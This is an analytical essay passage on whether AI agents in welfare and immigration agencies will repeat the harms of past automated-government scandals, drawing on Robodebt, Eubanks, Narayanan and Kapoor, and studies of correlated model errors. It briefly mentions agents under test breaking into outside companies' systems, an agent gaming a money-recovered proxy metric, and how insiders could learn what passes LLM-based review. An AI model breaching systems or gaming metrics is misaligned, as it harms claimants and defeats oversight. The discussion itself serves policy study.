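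Her three case studies, in Indiana, Los Angeles and the Pittsburgh area, support some of her claims better than others. *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor* (2018), a review in Pacific Standard, says she gives no real example of the police exploitation she warns about, which leaves that danger "plausible but speculative". The reviewer also thinks that only the Pittsburgh case, a model that predicts child abuse and neglect, shows something distinctly modern rather than just "a new flavor for old brutality". If so, even the book that argues most strongly for continuity contains a partial exception.

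### Systems that do not work

Many critics of AI assume that it does what its sellers claim and worry about the consequences. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, think that this skips a step, because many systems that organisations have put into use simply do not work. They took a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, collected largely by journalists, and picked out 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused harm. They then sorted the failures into four groups:

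- Impossible tasks, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal.
- Engineering failures, such as a bad design or missing safeguards.
- Failures after deployment, when conditions differ from those the designers expected.
- Communication failures, when sellers exaggerate what a product can do.

One case these critics cite is from British immigration, where a 2014 BBC investigation found that some foreign students had paid other people to sit their English tests. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for stand-ins and classified 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 per cent as questionable. The Home Office started cancelling visas even though it lacked the expertise to check these results and had not yet asked an outside expert. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1 and 30 per cent, which would mean about 340 to 10,000 wrong accusations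 among the roughly 34,000 invalid tests. Of 12,500 people who appealed against immigration decisions, 3,600 won, though few did so by disproving the cheating.

Idaho's formula for disability support failed at an earlier stage, when its designers prepared the data. They threw out two-thirds of the historical records, which contained errors or made no sense, and built the formula from the rest. The state at first called the formula a trade secret, and staff who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results.

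Raji and colleagues called fears of humans losing control of a very intelligent agent "extremely premature", because such fears depend on the industry being able to build systems that reliably pursue any clearly stated goal. That judgement was about 2022, when far fewer systems could plan and carry out a series of actions, so it should not count as evidence about what agents can do now. Their point about buyers holds up better. A government department that cannot check a voice recognition system is unlikely to find it easier to check an agent that does many different tasks, and officials may be less inclined to try if the product is more capable.

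### What the critics' argument predicts

These writers mostly discuss older systems, but together their arguments imply some predictions about AI agents in government.

| Question | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed first? | People who depend on the agency and cannot afford a lawyer, such as disabled people, benefit claimants and migrants | Agents harm companies and well-off taxpayers just as early and as badly |
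| Which agencies do it? | Those with a target for savings or recovered money, using software their staff cannot check | Agencies that are trying to enrol people cause just as much harm |
| What goes wrong? | Agents miss exceptions, match the wrong records and treat confusion as dishonesty, and errors against claimants last longest | Most of the mistakes are of types that older systems never made |

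The early government projects neither confirm nor refute the critics' prediction. Estonia's chatbot answers enquiries and Britain's planned employment agent is supposed to give guidance, so neither collects debts or cuts support. The critics would expect serious harm to begin when a benefits or immigration agency uses an agent to save money.

### Do the famous failures mislead?

The scandals became famous because they were disastrous, so they cannot show how often automation harms people. If six of a country's 500 automated benefit systems fail badly, someone who studies only those six will find harm every time, although the other 494 may work well. If the country had only eight systems, the same six case studies would show that most of its systems had failed. The real number of systems is certainly large, since every American state had automated a significant part of its benefits administration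 by 2008. The 283 failures that Raji and colleagues found do not give a failure rate either, because their database collects only incidents and controversies.

Automation may also improve on what it replaces. Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, argues that algorithms could make more accurate decisions and serve democratic institutions more faithfully than officials do, though with less empathy. Moynihan also sees benefits in some automation, such as renewing people's Medicaid coverage without making them reapply. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes Eubanks's Indiana case as terrible but her Los Angeles case as much less so.

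Calo and Citron acknowledge that they know about their examples because people sued, and such cases are presumably among the worst. They add that many other failures may never reach a court. Australian evidence supports that point. Only about one in every 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal, according to Carney, and the apportionment error, which involved small sums, lasted 16 years before anyone noticed. So a typical system is probably less harmful than the known cases suggest, though more systems probably make mistakes than those cases show.

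Good figures on a whole system are rare. In one quarter, 641,135 Australian jobseekers had obligations to meet under the system that suspends payments, and it issued suspensions to 194,670 of them, or 30 per cent. The consultancy Deloitte could not confirm that any aspect of the system complied with the law. Even these figures do not show how many of the suspensions were wrong.

The objection weakens the continuity thesis less than it weakens a general case against automation. The thesis is about the kind of harm agents will cause, not how often they will cause it, so it could be true even if most agents work well. But selection also affects the evidence about causes. Lawsuits and public inquiries are meant to establish who was responsible, so the cases they document tend to be ones where an institution was at fault. An error from a strange interaction between two pieces of software, with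 no obvious culprit, is less likely to become a well-documented scandal.

### Could the critics recognise a new cause?

If critics blame the institution for every failure, they will miss any new technical cause. This is a bigger problem for some critics than for others. Citron's explanation is partly technical, since it depends on what happens when people turn legal language into code. She also describes the American "No Fly" list, which stopped innocent travellers because its software could not tell similar names apart. Someone using her approach could notice if agents began to fail for a new reason. Eubanks's history is less helpful here, because she explains why governments direct such systems at the poor but says much less about why different systems make different mistakes.

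A wish to save money or punish people does not explain all of Australia's failures. The apportionment error, for example, did not consistently favour the government. The jobseeker system followed an expert review that had found most penalties unwarranted, and Carney calls the policy behind it sensible. It went wrong largely because the government underinvested in the software the new law required. Underinvestment is still an institutional failing, but it could affect a generous program as easily as a harsh one.

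Peterson shows how a technical change could matter even if the institution's aims stay central. Suppose a new government wants to turn a regulator against its opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, it has to persuade many officers to read the rules selectively. Some will refuse, others will apply the new reading unevenly, and somebody may tell a journalist. If the agency reviews cases with a language model, the government needs far fewer people to cooperate. The model can process many cases and write justifications for them, and officials can keep revising a submission until it passes.

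In Peterson's model, each action either passes review or gets flagged for delay, revision or blocking. Consistent criteria make violations easier to see, but they also make it easier for insiders to learn what will pass. Once the checks deter obvious violations, a reform that makes the system both more standardised and easier to audit can increase the danger from a government acting in bad faith. Peterson accepts that any standardised procedure can create this problem, but thinks generative AI makes it worse because agencies can use it for so many tasks.

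Robodebt gives this idea limited support. Staff objections did not stop the scheme. Before it, people were protected mainly because officers could read only so many files. An agent could remove that limit even for work that simple matching software could not do, such as reading documents and writing individual letters. A government could then pursue an old aim in cases where it previously had too few willing or available staff.

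The critics' argument is more useful for predicting who will be harmed, and how long agencies will tolerate it, than for predicting what will go wrong inside an AI agent. A direct test would compare agencies that want to pay people with agencies that want money back, both using similar AI agents. If false records and wrong decisions were equally common in both groups, but the first group corrected them much sooner, the harm would start with the technology but its duration would depend on the institution.

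## Why the "AI as normal technology" view expects continuity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also expect mostly familiar harms, but they reason from the history of technology rather than from benefits agencies. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society roughly as electricity and the internet did. The changes will be large but will take decades, and people and organisations will decide their form. By "normal", they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They describe this as a worldview and as the median outcome they expect, attach no probabilities to it, and leave out military AI.

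### Why new methods reach important decisions slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several stages between a new AI method and its effects on society. Invention produces the method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns it into products. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use. Each stage takes time, so a sudden improvement in AI models does not cause an equally sudden change in what agencies do with them.

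"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024. About 40 per cent of American adults had used it, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

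Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most serious. Their evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. The list comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which Narayanan co-wrote. Most of these systems use statistical techniques that are decades old, chiefly regression, which adds up a few of a person's characteristics using weights fitted to past cases. None of the systems uses a transformer, the design behind today's language models.

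Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, because complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. The company Epic sold hospitals a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so its predictions in testing partly reflected what doctors had already concluded. In real hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

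However, the same example weakens the claim that caution slows adoption. Wang and colleagues report that hundreds of American hospitals were using Epic's tool within about five years of its 2017 release. A faulty product spread quickly through one of the most safety-conscious parts of the economy, and outside researchers did not publish the main evidence against it until 2021.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that agencies lag because newer methods often predict people's lives no better than old ones. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, had access to 137 pieces of information about each person, but a simple formula using two did nearly as well. An agency in that position gains little by upgrading. But AI agents can read files and write letters, which regression cannot do, so the slow uptake of modern prediction models is weak evidence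 about how quickly agencies will adopt agents.

### Control without approving every step

Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of AI control concentrate too much on two extremes. One is to train the model to behave well and leave safety decisions to it. The other is to have a person approve everything it does, which they think removes most of the benefit of automation. They expect that either the reviewer will start approving decisions without checking them or a less careful competitor will win. In Michigan, 44 per cent of the fraud findings with some human involvement were wrong, which fits the first outcome.

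Between the extremes are many methods that engineers already use for other software. A benefits office could apply them to an agent that recovers overpayments:

- **Auditing:** staff compare a sample of the agent's debts with the original pay records, before launch and regularly afterwards.
- **Monitoring:** the office gets an alert when the share of disputed letters rises.
- **Least privilege:** the agent gets only the access it needs, so it can read earnings records but cannot change them.
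- **Fail-safe:** if a pay record is missing, the system raises no debt.
- **Circuit breaker:** all letters stop once the agent has sent more than a fixed number in a day.
- **Reversibility:** the office waits before collecting, so that it can cancel a debt without having to refund anyone.

None of these remedies requires a scientific advance. A fail-safe alone would have prevented much of the harm in Robodebt, where software averaged people's income when they didn't respond. If these remedies also work on agents, then agents are less different from older systems than they seem, at least in how their harms can be remedied.

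The argument is weakest on whether a benefits agency would use such controls. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to be the main reason organisations use them, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be good business. But claimants cannot switch to another agency, and Australian officials counted a false debt as a saving if somebody paid it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the general problem, and describe how mining, meatpacking and steamboat companies neglected safety when other people suffered the consequences, until regulation forced them to improve. A debt-collecting agency fits that description well, except that the government would have to regulate itself.

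Narayanan and Kapoor also think that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. They make this argument in response to the fear that a powerful AI might take an instruction too literally. The argument is reasonable for companies that pay for their own accidents, but governments have a worse record. Australian officials knew from the 2015 trials that most people would not respond to Robodebt's letters, and they expanded the scheme anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, which the city had evidently not tested enough.

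### What they say about government

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI amplifies existing problems is the part of their view closest to the continuity thesis. They list harms such as entrenched discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power, and trace them to people and organisations that use AI for their own interests. They think that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter far more than the catastrophes that others fear. On this argument, AI in a benefits office could let managers who already put savings before accuracy do so in more cases.

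But the essay does not discuss Robodebt, the Dutch scandal or MiDAS, or predict that agents will repeat them. In their few remarks on public administration, Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments lose trust when they adopt AI too quickly, and they describe many uses of AI by the US Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, as dubious. They also think governments can be too slow. People already ask commercial chatbots about complicated tax and welfare rules, partly because governments offer so little help of that kind.

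"AI as Normal Technology" also objects to laws that treat all "benefits adjudication" as high-risk, because the same office might use one program to decide claims and another, fairly harmless one to turn scanned forms into text. It also warns that a strict legal line between fully automated decisions and all others would discourage new forms of oversight. The essay therefore supports the continuity thesis by implication, through a general account of why technology does harm that readers have to apply to welfare agencies themselves.

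### The case against predicting people's futures

*Against Predictive Optimization* deals with such decisions more directly. Wang and colleagues use "predictive optimization" for machine learning systems that predict a future outcome for an individual, when somebody uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples, and chose eight important ones to study closely. The eight included COMPAS, software for hiring and lending, and a model that helps officials in the Pittsburgh area decide which families to investigate. They then set out seven flaws.

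| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting higher bail because someone may reoffend can make them more likely to reoffend |
| Designers measure a stand-in for what they care about | A health program predicted patients' costs in place of their needs, although people with poor access to care can be ill and cost little |
| The training data do not match the people affected | Courts used a risk tool in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data |
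| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS |
| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones |
| People cannot contest the result | Dutch parents had no effective way to correct false data |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their own |

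In their online summary, Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence of every flaw in each of the eight systems. They conclude that any such system should be considered illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws. This would shift the burden of proof from campaigners, who currently have to prove that a system does harm, to the people who build and use the system.

Most of the welfare scandals fall outside this definition. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude the software that decided welfare claims in Indiana, because it applied rules that people had written by hand. Robodebt's income averaging would be excluded for the same reason. The paper cites the Dutch case but describes the algorithm as having wrongly accused 30,000 parents, which blames the software too much for what officials and the repayment rule did.

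The exclusion rests on a distinction between software that applies an existing rule and software that works out the rule from past cases. Wang and colleagues argue that the two raise very different problems, and that policy debates have suffered because people treat them as the same. An agent told to "recover overpayments" fits neither description, because it may use a different method for each file. By the paper's reasoning, such an agent needs a separate analysis. This complicates the continuity thesis, because the analysis might find a new cause of harm.

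Some of the seven flaws would still carry over. If the office judges its agent by the money it recovers, as a proxy for debts correctly identified, the agent can raise that figure by pursuing people who pay without arguing. Appeals would still need staff, which would reduce the savings that led the office to buy the agent.

### Agreement and disagreement with the critics

The link to the critics of automated government is clearest in Narayanan's (2025) book chapter *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*. He argues that researchers have spent too much effort on the statistical fairness of algorithms and too little on the organisations that use them. In his view, a biased score is often a symptom of an institution that was already failing. He cites Eubanks for the idea that welfare technology distracts from society's failure to deal with poverty, and calls making such software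 statistically fair "a bandage for a bandage".

Narayanan also blames the lack of explanations and appeals, particularly where governments have used software to accuse people of welfare fraud. Agencies and sellers resist these protections because they require staff, which automation was supposed to reduce. He says sellers often promise full automation and then, once errors appear, point to small print that says a human must make the final decision.

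He agrees with Citron that programmers end up making policy, and adds a reason for it. Officials usually compare actual policies and discover by choosing between them what they are willing to give up, rather than ranking their values first. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this "muddling through" in 1959. Conventional software needs a stated goal from the start, and if officials cannot supply one, technical staff may choose whatever is easiest to program. An agent can work from a vague goal, but it then has to settle the conflicts between speed, accuracy and hardship that officials avoided.

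The two groups differ most over whether better technology could help. Calo and Citron doubt that officials will ever understand their systems well enough. Narayanan imagines a "street-level algorithm" that would deal with a claimant from start to finish. It would remember earlier conversations, explain its decisions, correct false data when the claimant sent proof, and pass unusual cases to a person. This is close to an AI agent, and he presents it as a research goal. He wrote in August 2025 that nobody was close to building one, partly because language models can sound as if they understand a policy when they do not. Until one exists, he thinks predictive tools should only support human decisions.

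Citron's remedy is the protections of a hearing, and Eubanks's is a different approach to poverty. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on testing, monitoring and the ability to recover from failures. They also share some of the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's concern that American agencies are so attached to procedure that they do their jobs badly. This concern seems to conflict with Narayanan's call for more appeals. The two are compatible if agencies need fewer hurdles before they try a system and people need stronger protection once it makes decisions about them, although Narayanan does not put it that way.

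In a mostly favourable review of their work for Jotwell in June 2026, the legal scholar Paul Ohm points out that in *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor are scathing about predictive software that companies sell to "broken" institutions but quite optimistic about generative AI. Ohm also thinks they rely too much on recovery from harm and say too little about how AI will strengthen companies that are already too powerful. Their optimism is harder to justify for a benefits office than for AI in general, because the institution buying the agent may be the same one that bought the bad risk score.

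### Slow to arrive and fast to run

The continuity thesis is that agents will do familiar harm faster and to more people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI will spread slowly in the high-stakes work where such harm occurs. The two claims are compatible because the first is about how many cases a system handles once an agency has switched it on, and the second is about how long agencies take to adopt the technology.

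Robodebt used techniques that had been routine for many years, but once the department automated them, it could send out thousands of notifications a week.

Suppose a country has 50 benefits offices, each of which makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year. Every year, two of them switch to AI agents, which handle ten times as many cases with the same error rate, so each of those offices then makes 10,000 wrong decisions a year. The national total rises from 50,000 to 68,000 in the first year and 140,000 in the fifth. This near-tripling over five years looks like gradual diffusion, but errors rise tenfold at once for people who depend on an office that switches.

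If only a few agencies use agents for important decisions over the next several years, older software and human officials will continue to cause most of the harm, and the thesis's claim of harm "at larger scale" will be true only in those agencies. Slow adoption would also give other agencies time to learn from early failures. It is doubtful that they would use it, since Australia's jobseeker system kept applying the wrong rules after Robodebt had become a national scandal.

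Adoption could also be faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They describe AI as climbing a "ladder of generality", where each step reduces the work needed to make a computer do a new task. Epic had to build a model specifically for sepsis, but an office that already pays for a general-purpose assistant may only need to write instructions for it and connect it to a database. They reply that important uses still need years of testing and adjustment, as self-driving cars did. This is a good argument about careful agencies, but it is weaker for an agency that wants to save money quickly.

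### What the authors added in 2026

The American journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their calm about its dangers. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they replied that these were two separate arguments. Economic effects are slow, they argued, because firms have to build products and change how they work. The danger from deliberate misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

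Slow diffusion offers only limited reassurance. It may delay a benefits agency from giving an agent control of debt recovery, but it does not delay a criminal who uses one to break into the agency's records. Kapoor and Narayanan list small government agencies among the organisations at real risk because their defences are weak. The continuity thesis does not cover this harm, since it concerns what public bodies do with agents, but the stolen records may belong to the same claimants the agency pursues for debts.

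Thompson thinks the risks justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to prepare society to withstand attacks and recover from them. They think a restriction needs stronger justification when it rests on harm that has not yet happened, falls on people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. This can be reconciled with the 2023 paper's call for developers to justify predictive systems in advance, because a benefits agency is directly responsible for its own decisions and automated welfare systems have a long record of actual harm. Their reply is consistent with a government requiring an agency to show that an AI agent works before using it on claimants.

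"AI as Normal Technology" also admits that its approach depends on competent government, and that the US government is not good at the ordinary lawmaking, funding and coordination the approach requires. This is a serious concession, because the critics' main evidence is cases in which governments ignored warnings for years.

Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues wrote another piece that month for *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter named after the essay. They examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about US$900. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long. Google had released neither the prompt nor the code, so nobody outside the company could check how much the agents had copied from existing systems. Even so, the five writers accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for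 very long periods with little or no help.

In 2025 they had called the gap between what AI can do and what it can do reliably a major barrier to useful agents. As that barrier weakens, their forecast depends more on organisations being slow and careful. Both pieces appeared before the incidents of summer 2026, in which agents under test broke into outside companies' systems, so neither addresses whether such behaviour fits their view.

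### Does gradual change mean familiar harm?

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor object that slow change can still lead to something new. An agency could take 20 years to hand its work to AI agents and end up with a kind of failure that no earlier agency had. We can infer from the speed of diffusion when the harm will arrive and how much warning there will be, but not what causes it, whom it hurts or how to repair it.

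The historical examples in "AI as Normal Technology" support the objection that a technology can be normal in the paper's sense and still create new kinds of harm. Electricity spread slowly, and factories then changed their layout, training and how much freedom workers had. The Industrial Revolution, which the paper cites as a precedent for AI's social harms, brought overcrowded cities, harsh factory work and new political movements, including socialism. These were not just the problems of farming villages on a larger scale.

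"AI as Normal Technology" counts even transformative technologies as normal, so it arguably never promised that AI's harms would be mostly the same as earlier ones. That defends the essay but weakens the continuity thesis, which needs that claim. Ohm thinks the word "normal" rightly puts the burden of proof on people who expect AI to be unlike any earlier technology. This is a sensible starting assumption, but it is not evidence about how an agent will fail.

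The "AI as normal technology" view bears on the thesis through its amplifier argument, which concerns causes, and its account of control, which concerns remedies. The benefit scandals support the amplifier argument well, because officials' aims explain much of what went wrong. The account of control is less secure, because its methods work when organisations use them, and the agencies in those scandals had little reason to.

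### Two predictions about the limits of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that others can test. They think there are few important mental tasks in which AI will leave people far behind, as it has in chess, because in many areas the remaining errors come from chance and trained people are already close to the limit. They named two such areas:

- **Forecasting:** AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple software to help them.
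- **Persuasion:** AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

The forecasting prediction still held in the first half of 2026, though it looked less safe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI models with people, the models had overtaken the median member of the public but remained about 20 per cent behind "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record. If progress continued at the same rate, the models would catch up around the middle of 2027. Even that would not refute the prediction, because the models would not yet have outperformed superforecasters, and teams with software should do better than individuals.

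The prediction about persuasion is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an experiment that tested whether a language model could persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They think such tests reveal little about whether AI could talk people into something dangerous, since the amount is small and people often donate voluntarily. If an AI system raised far more money for charity than professional canvassers could, that would count against the idea that skilled people are already near the limit of persuasion, but it would not clearly refute the prediction. Restricting the claim to dangerous persuasion makes it difficult to refute, because researchers cannot ethically try to talk people into serious harm.

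The prediction offers little protection to claimants who are told to pay debts they don't owe, even though paying would be against their interests. It compares AI with trained people, but a benefits office would be using an agent to replace a standard letter. The agent could persuade many more people to pay false debts than the letter did, even if it were no better at this than an experienced debt collector.

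## Whether speed and scale change the pattern of harm

Critics of automated government and supporters of the "AI as normal technology" view both think that AI's speed and scale mainly increase the amount of harm institutions already do. In *How AI Will Change Democracy*, the American security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that a big enough change in amount can produce a different activity. He has developed this argument with the data scientist Nathan Sanders.

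Schneier agrees with part of the continuity thesis, since he expects AI to affect society mostly by doing things that people already do competently. But he thinks a task can change when AI takes it over, in four ways:

- Speed. Trading programs buy and sell shares much faster than people can.
- Scale. AI could run millions of social media accounts at once.
- Scope. Software could enforce a law so widely that nobody can evade it.
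- Sophistication. Programs that play the board game Go have invented new strategies.

Schneier's earlier version of the argument, in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), covered only speed, scale and scope. He wrote there that automated share trading may do what trading always did, but at superhuman speed it "becomes something different".

His most useful example for government is law enforcement. Nearly every driver breaks a traffic rule sometimes, and the police catch few of these violations. If cameras and software caught every one, the law would be the same but people would drive very differently. The effect of benefit rules could change in the same way. Suppose an agency reclaims a family's whole benefit if one receipt is missing, and 3,000 of its 10,000 families have lost a receipt. Staff have time to check 200 files a year, picked at random, so about 60 families lose their benefit. If an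 AI agent checked every file, all 3,000 would lose it. Parliament may have accepted the rule only because it expected officials to apply it rarely.

Full enforcement of a harsh rule changes who gets hurt, because everyone who makes an ordinary mistake loses their benefit, instead of a few unlucky families. A defender of the continuity thesis can answer that the rule is still the cause and that parliament can soften it. The defender is right about the cause. Robodebt's rise in volume also came from removing a limit on staff time, which did not require an AI agent.

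Schneier doesn't say how large a change in speed or scale has to be before it counts as a change in kind. His Go example is also about using new methods rather than doing an old task faster. The three tests of cause, pattern and remedy are more precise, and share trading is a good case to apply them to because it is already automated.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost nearly US$1 trillion in value within minutes and took over half an hour to recover (Goehmann, *AI and the stock market*, 2025). Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

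The crash began with a sale by one investor. Cydney Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, cites a New York Times report that the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed used a program to sell US$4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value depends on later share prices. Traders would usually spread a sale of that size over about five hours, but the program took 20 minutes because its instructions ignored price and time.

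Investors were already nervous about European debt that day. According to CNNMoney (2010), high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly, were among those who at first bought what the fund was selling. Then prices collapsed, and at its lowest the Dow Jones index was 9.1 per cent below where it had started the day. Some shares traded at absurd prices, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 per cent away from the shares' value at 2.40 pm.

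Schneier considers high-speed trading fundamentally different from ordinary trading. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the 2010 flash crash as a more ordinary problem, and use it to show that governments can regulate a dangerous new use of automation when one appears. The crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025) reports that the New York Stock Exchange now stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, again if it falls by 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20 per cent.

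Kapoor and Narayanan also think that few real-world tasks require superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they say engineers are good at building narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people control the overall system.

An old kind of mistake partly caused the crash. Somebody gave a program a bad instruction, and a price limit might have prevented much of the damage. But that instruction does not fully explain why the rest of the market failed. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quotes the regulators' warning that different trading programs can interact in ways that quickly leave sellers without buyers.

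*Systemic failures and organizational risk* treats systemic failures in algorithmic trading as normal accidents, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that a complex, tightly connected system will sooner or later produce even when people run it well. The study finds that one firm's careful practices can make the whole market less stable. For example, a firm might set its software to stop buying when prices move strangely. That protects the firm, but if every firm stops buying at once, nobody is left to buy.

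Nobody can trace all of this kind of harm to one institution's rule, as they can with a false welfare debt. It also spread to about 8,000 shares within minutes. Closing a market was a familiar remedy, but it had to be automatic because people could not react quickly enough. Schneier is therefore right about the pattern of harm, and Kapoor and Narayanan are right that regulators did not need a new kind of remedy.

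The crash is weaker evidence about benefits agencies. Everyone in a market can see the price fall, and an exchange can cancel a trade because it knows who bought what. No public measure shows wrong benefit decisions as they happen. But false debts do not usually make other agencies' computers issue more false debts, so a benefits agency may never have a crash of this kind. Such a crash would become more likely if agencies let their AI agents act on each other's decisions, for instance if a fraud warning in one office automatically stopped payments in three others.

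Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, expects that people will one day blame a financial crisis on widespread reliance on a single AI model or source of data. Lawfare supports his prediction by citing the 2010 Flash Crash. The crash is a poor example, because it came from different programs reacting to one another, while Gensler worries about many institutions making the same mistake. His worry is more relevant to public services, where several offices may buy the same model.

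### The same mistake everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman examine this danger in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They begin by arguing that an arbitrary decision by one employer or lender may wrong nobody.

Suppose a bank's software rejects everyone who went to a particular college, because the few graduates in its data happened to default on their loans. The rule is foolish and costs the bank good customers. But the bank doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own profits efficiently, so Creel and Hellman don't think a foolish rule wrongs them in itself. They make exceptions where the rule violates some other right, for example if the bank discriminates by race or has promised to use different criteria.

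Their view changes when many banks use the same rule. A graduate of that college now cannot get a loan anywhere, and an arbitrary rule cannot justify excluding someone from an important part of life. Even a rule that helps the banks make money may not justify it. The usual statistical tests of fairness do not solve the problem, because software can treat racial groups equally and still reject the same individuals every time.

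Suppose ten offices each run a hardship fund, and 100,000 qualified people apply to all ten. Each office wrongly refuses 20 per cent of them. The errors could be independent, so that a refusal by one office makes a refusal by another no more or less likely, or they could be identical because all ten offices share one rule.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 200,000 | 200,000 |
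| Average refusals per person | 2 | 2 |
| People whom no office refuses | About 10,700 | 80,000 |
| Chance that all ten refuse a given person | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 |
| People whom all ten refuse | Almost certainly none | 20,000 |

The chance of ten independent refusals is 0.2 to the power of ten, or about one in ten million. An auditor who checked one office at a time would find the same 20 per cent error rate in both cases, and would see the difference only by following the same person from office to office.

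Some applicants will be refused everywhere even if the offices share only some of their errors. Suppose each office wrongly refuses 20 per cent of applicants, and half of those refusals come from a fault that makes every office refuse the same people. One applicant in ten will still be refused everywhere, compared with one in five if the offices shared all their errors.

Creel and Hellman's argument does not transfer directly to a benefits office. They limit their claim about single decisions to fields such as hiring and lending, where nobody has set specific criteria. The law does set criteria for benefits, so even a single mistaken refusal wrongs a person who meets them. A claimant also usually has only one agency to apply to, so a person it refuses has nowhere else to apply.

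Supporters of the continuity thesis can make a strong case that correlated error is not new. Correlated error is the same mistake made in many places because they share a rule, a model or a supplier, and it is one of the best-documented harms of automated bureaucracy. A national benefits agency has always applied the same rule to everyone, and income averaging repeated one mistake across Australia. Agents could even reduce correlated error if they made different mistakes in different cases.

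Shared AI models could spread the same errors across institutions that believe they are deciding independently. A housing office, a benefits agency and a bank may each write their own rules, then use the same model to read applicants' documents. If the model misreads one kind of payslip, all three may turn the same person away. Officials at each institution could check their rules and find nothing wrong. Institutions that buy from different suppliers may still share errors. Creel and Hellman point out that companies often train their software on the same few datasets, and that American medical AI has relied heavily on patients from three states.

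### How often AI models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' errors are. They used two public collections of multiple-choice test results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

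In the collection of 71 models, when both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. In the larger collection, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against about 13 per cent for guessing. Models from the same company tended to agree more. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in more than 99 per cent of such cases, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

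More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Agencies that each carefully buy the best model available may therefore make similar errors. These tests covered models up to about late 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

Several copies of one model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents answered 50 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The errors of agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.679, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

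A standard formula converts the correlation between agents' errors into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. For N agents with an error correlation of ρ, that number is N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ). With ten agents and a correlation of 0.679, the result is about 1.4, so the nine extra copies of the model add less information than half an independent forecaster would. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time. If a benefits office used several copies of a model to check each other's decisions, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it looked.

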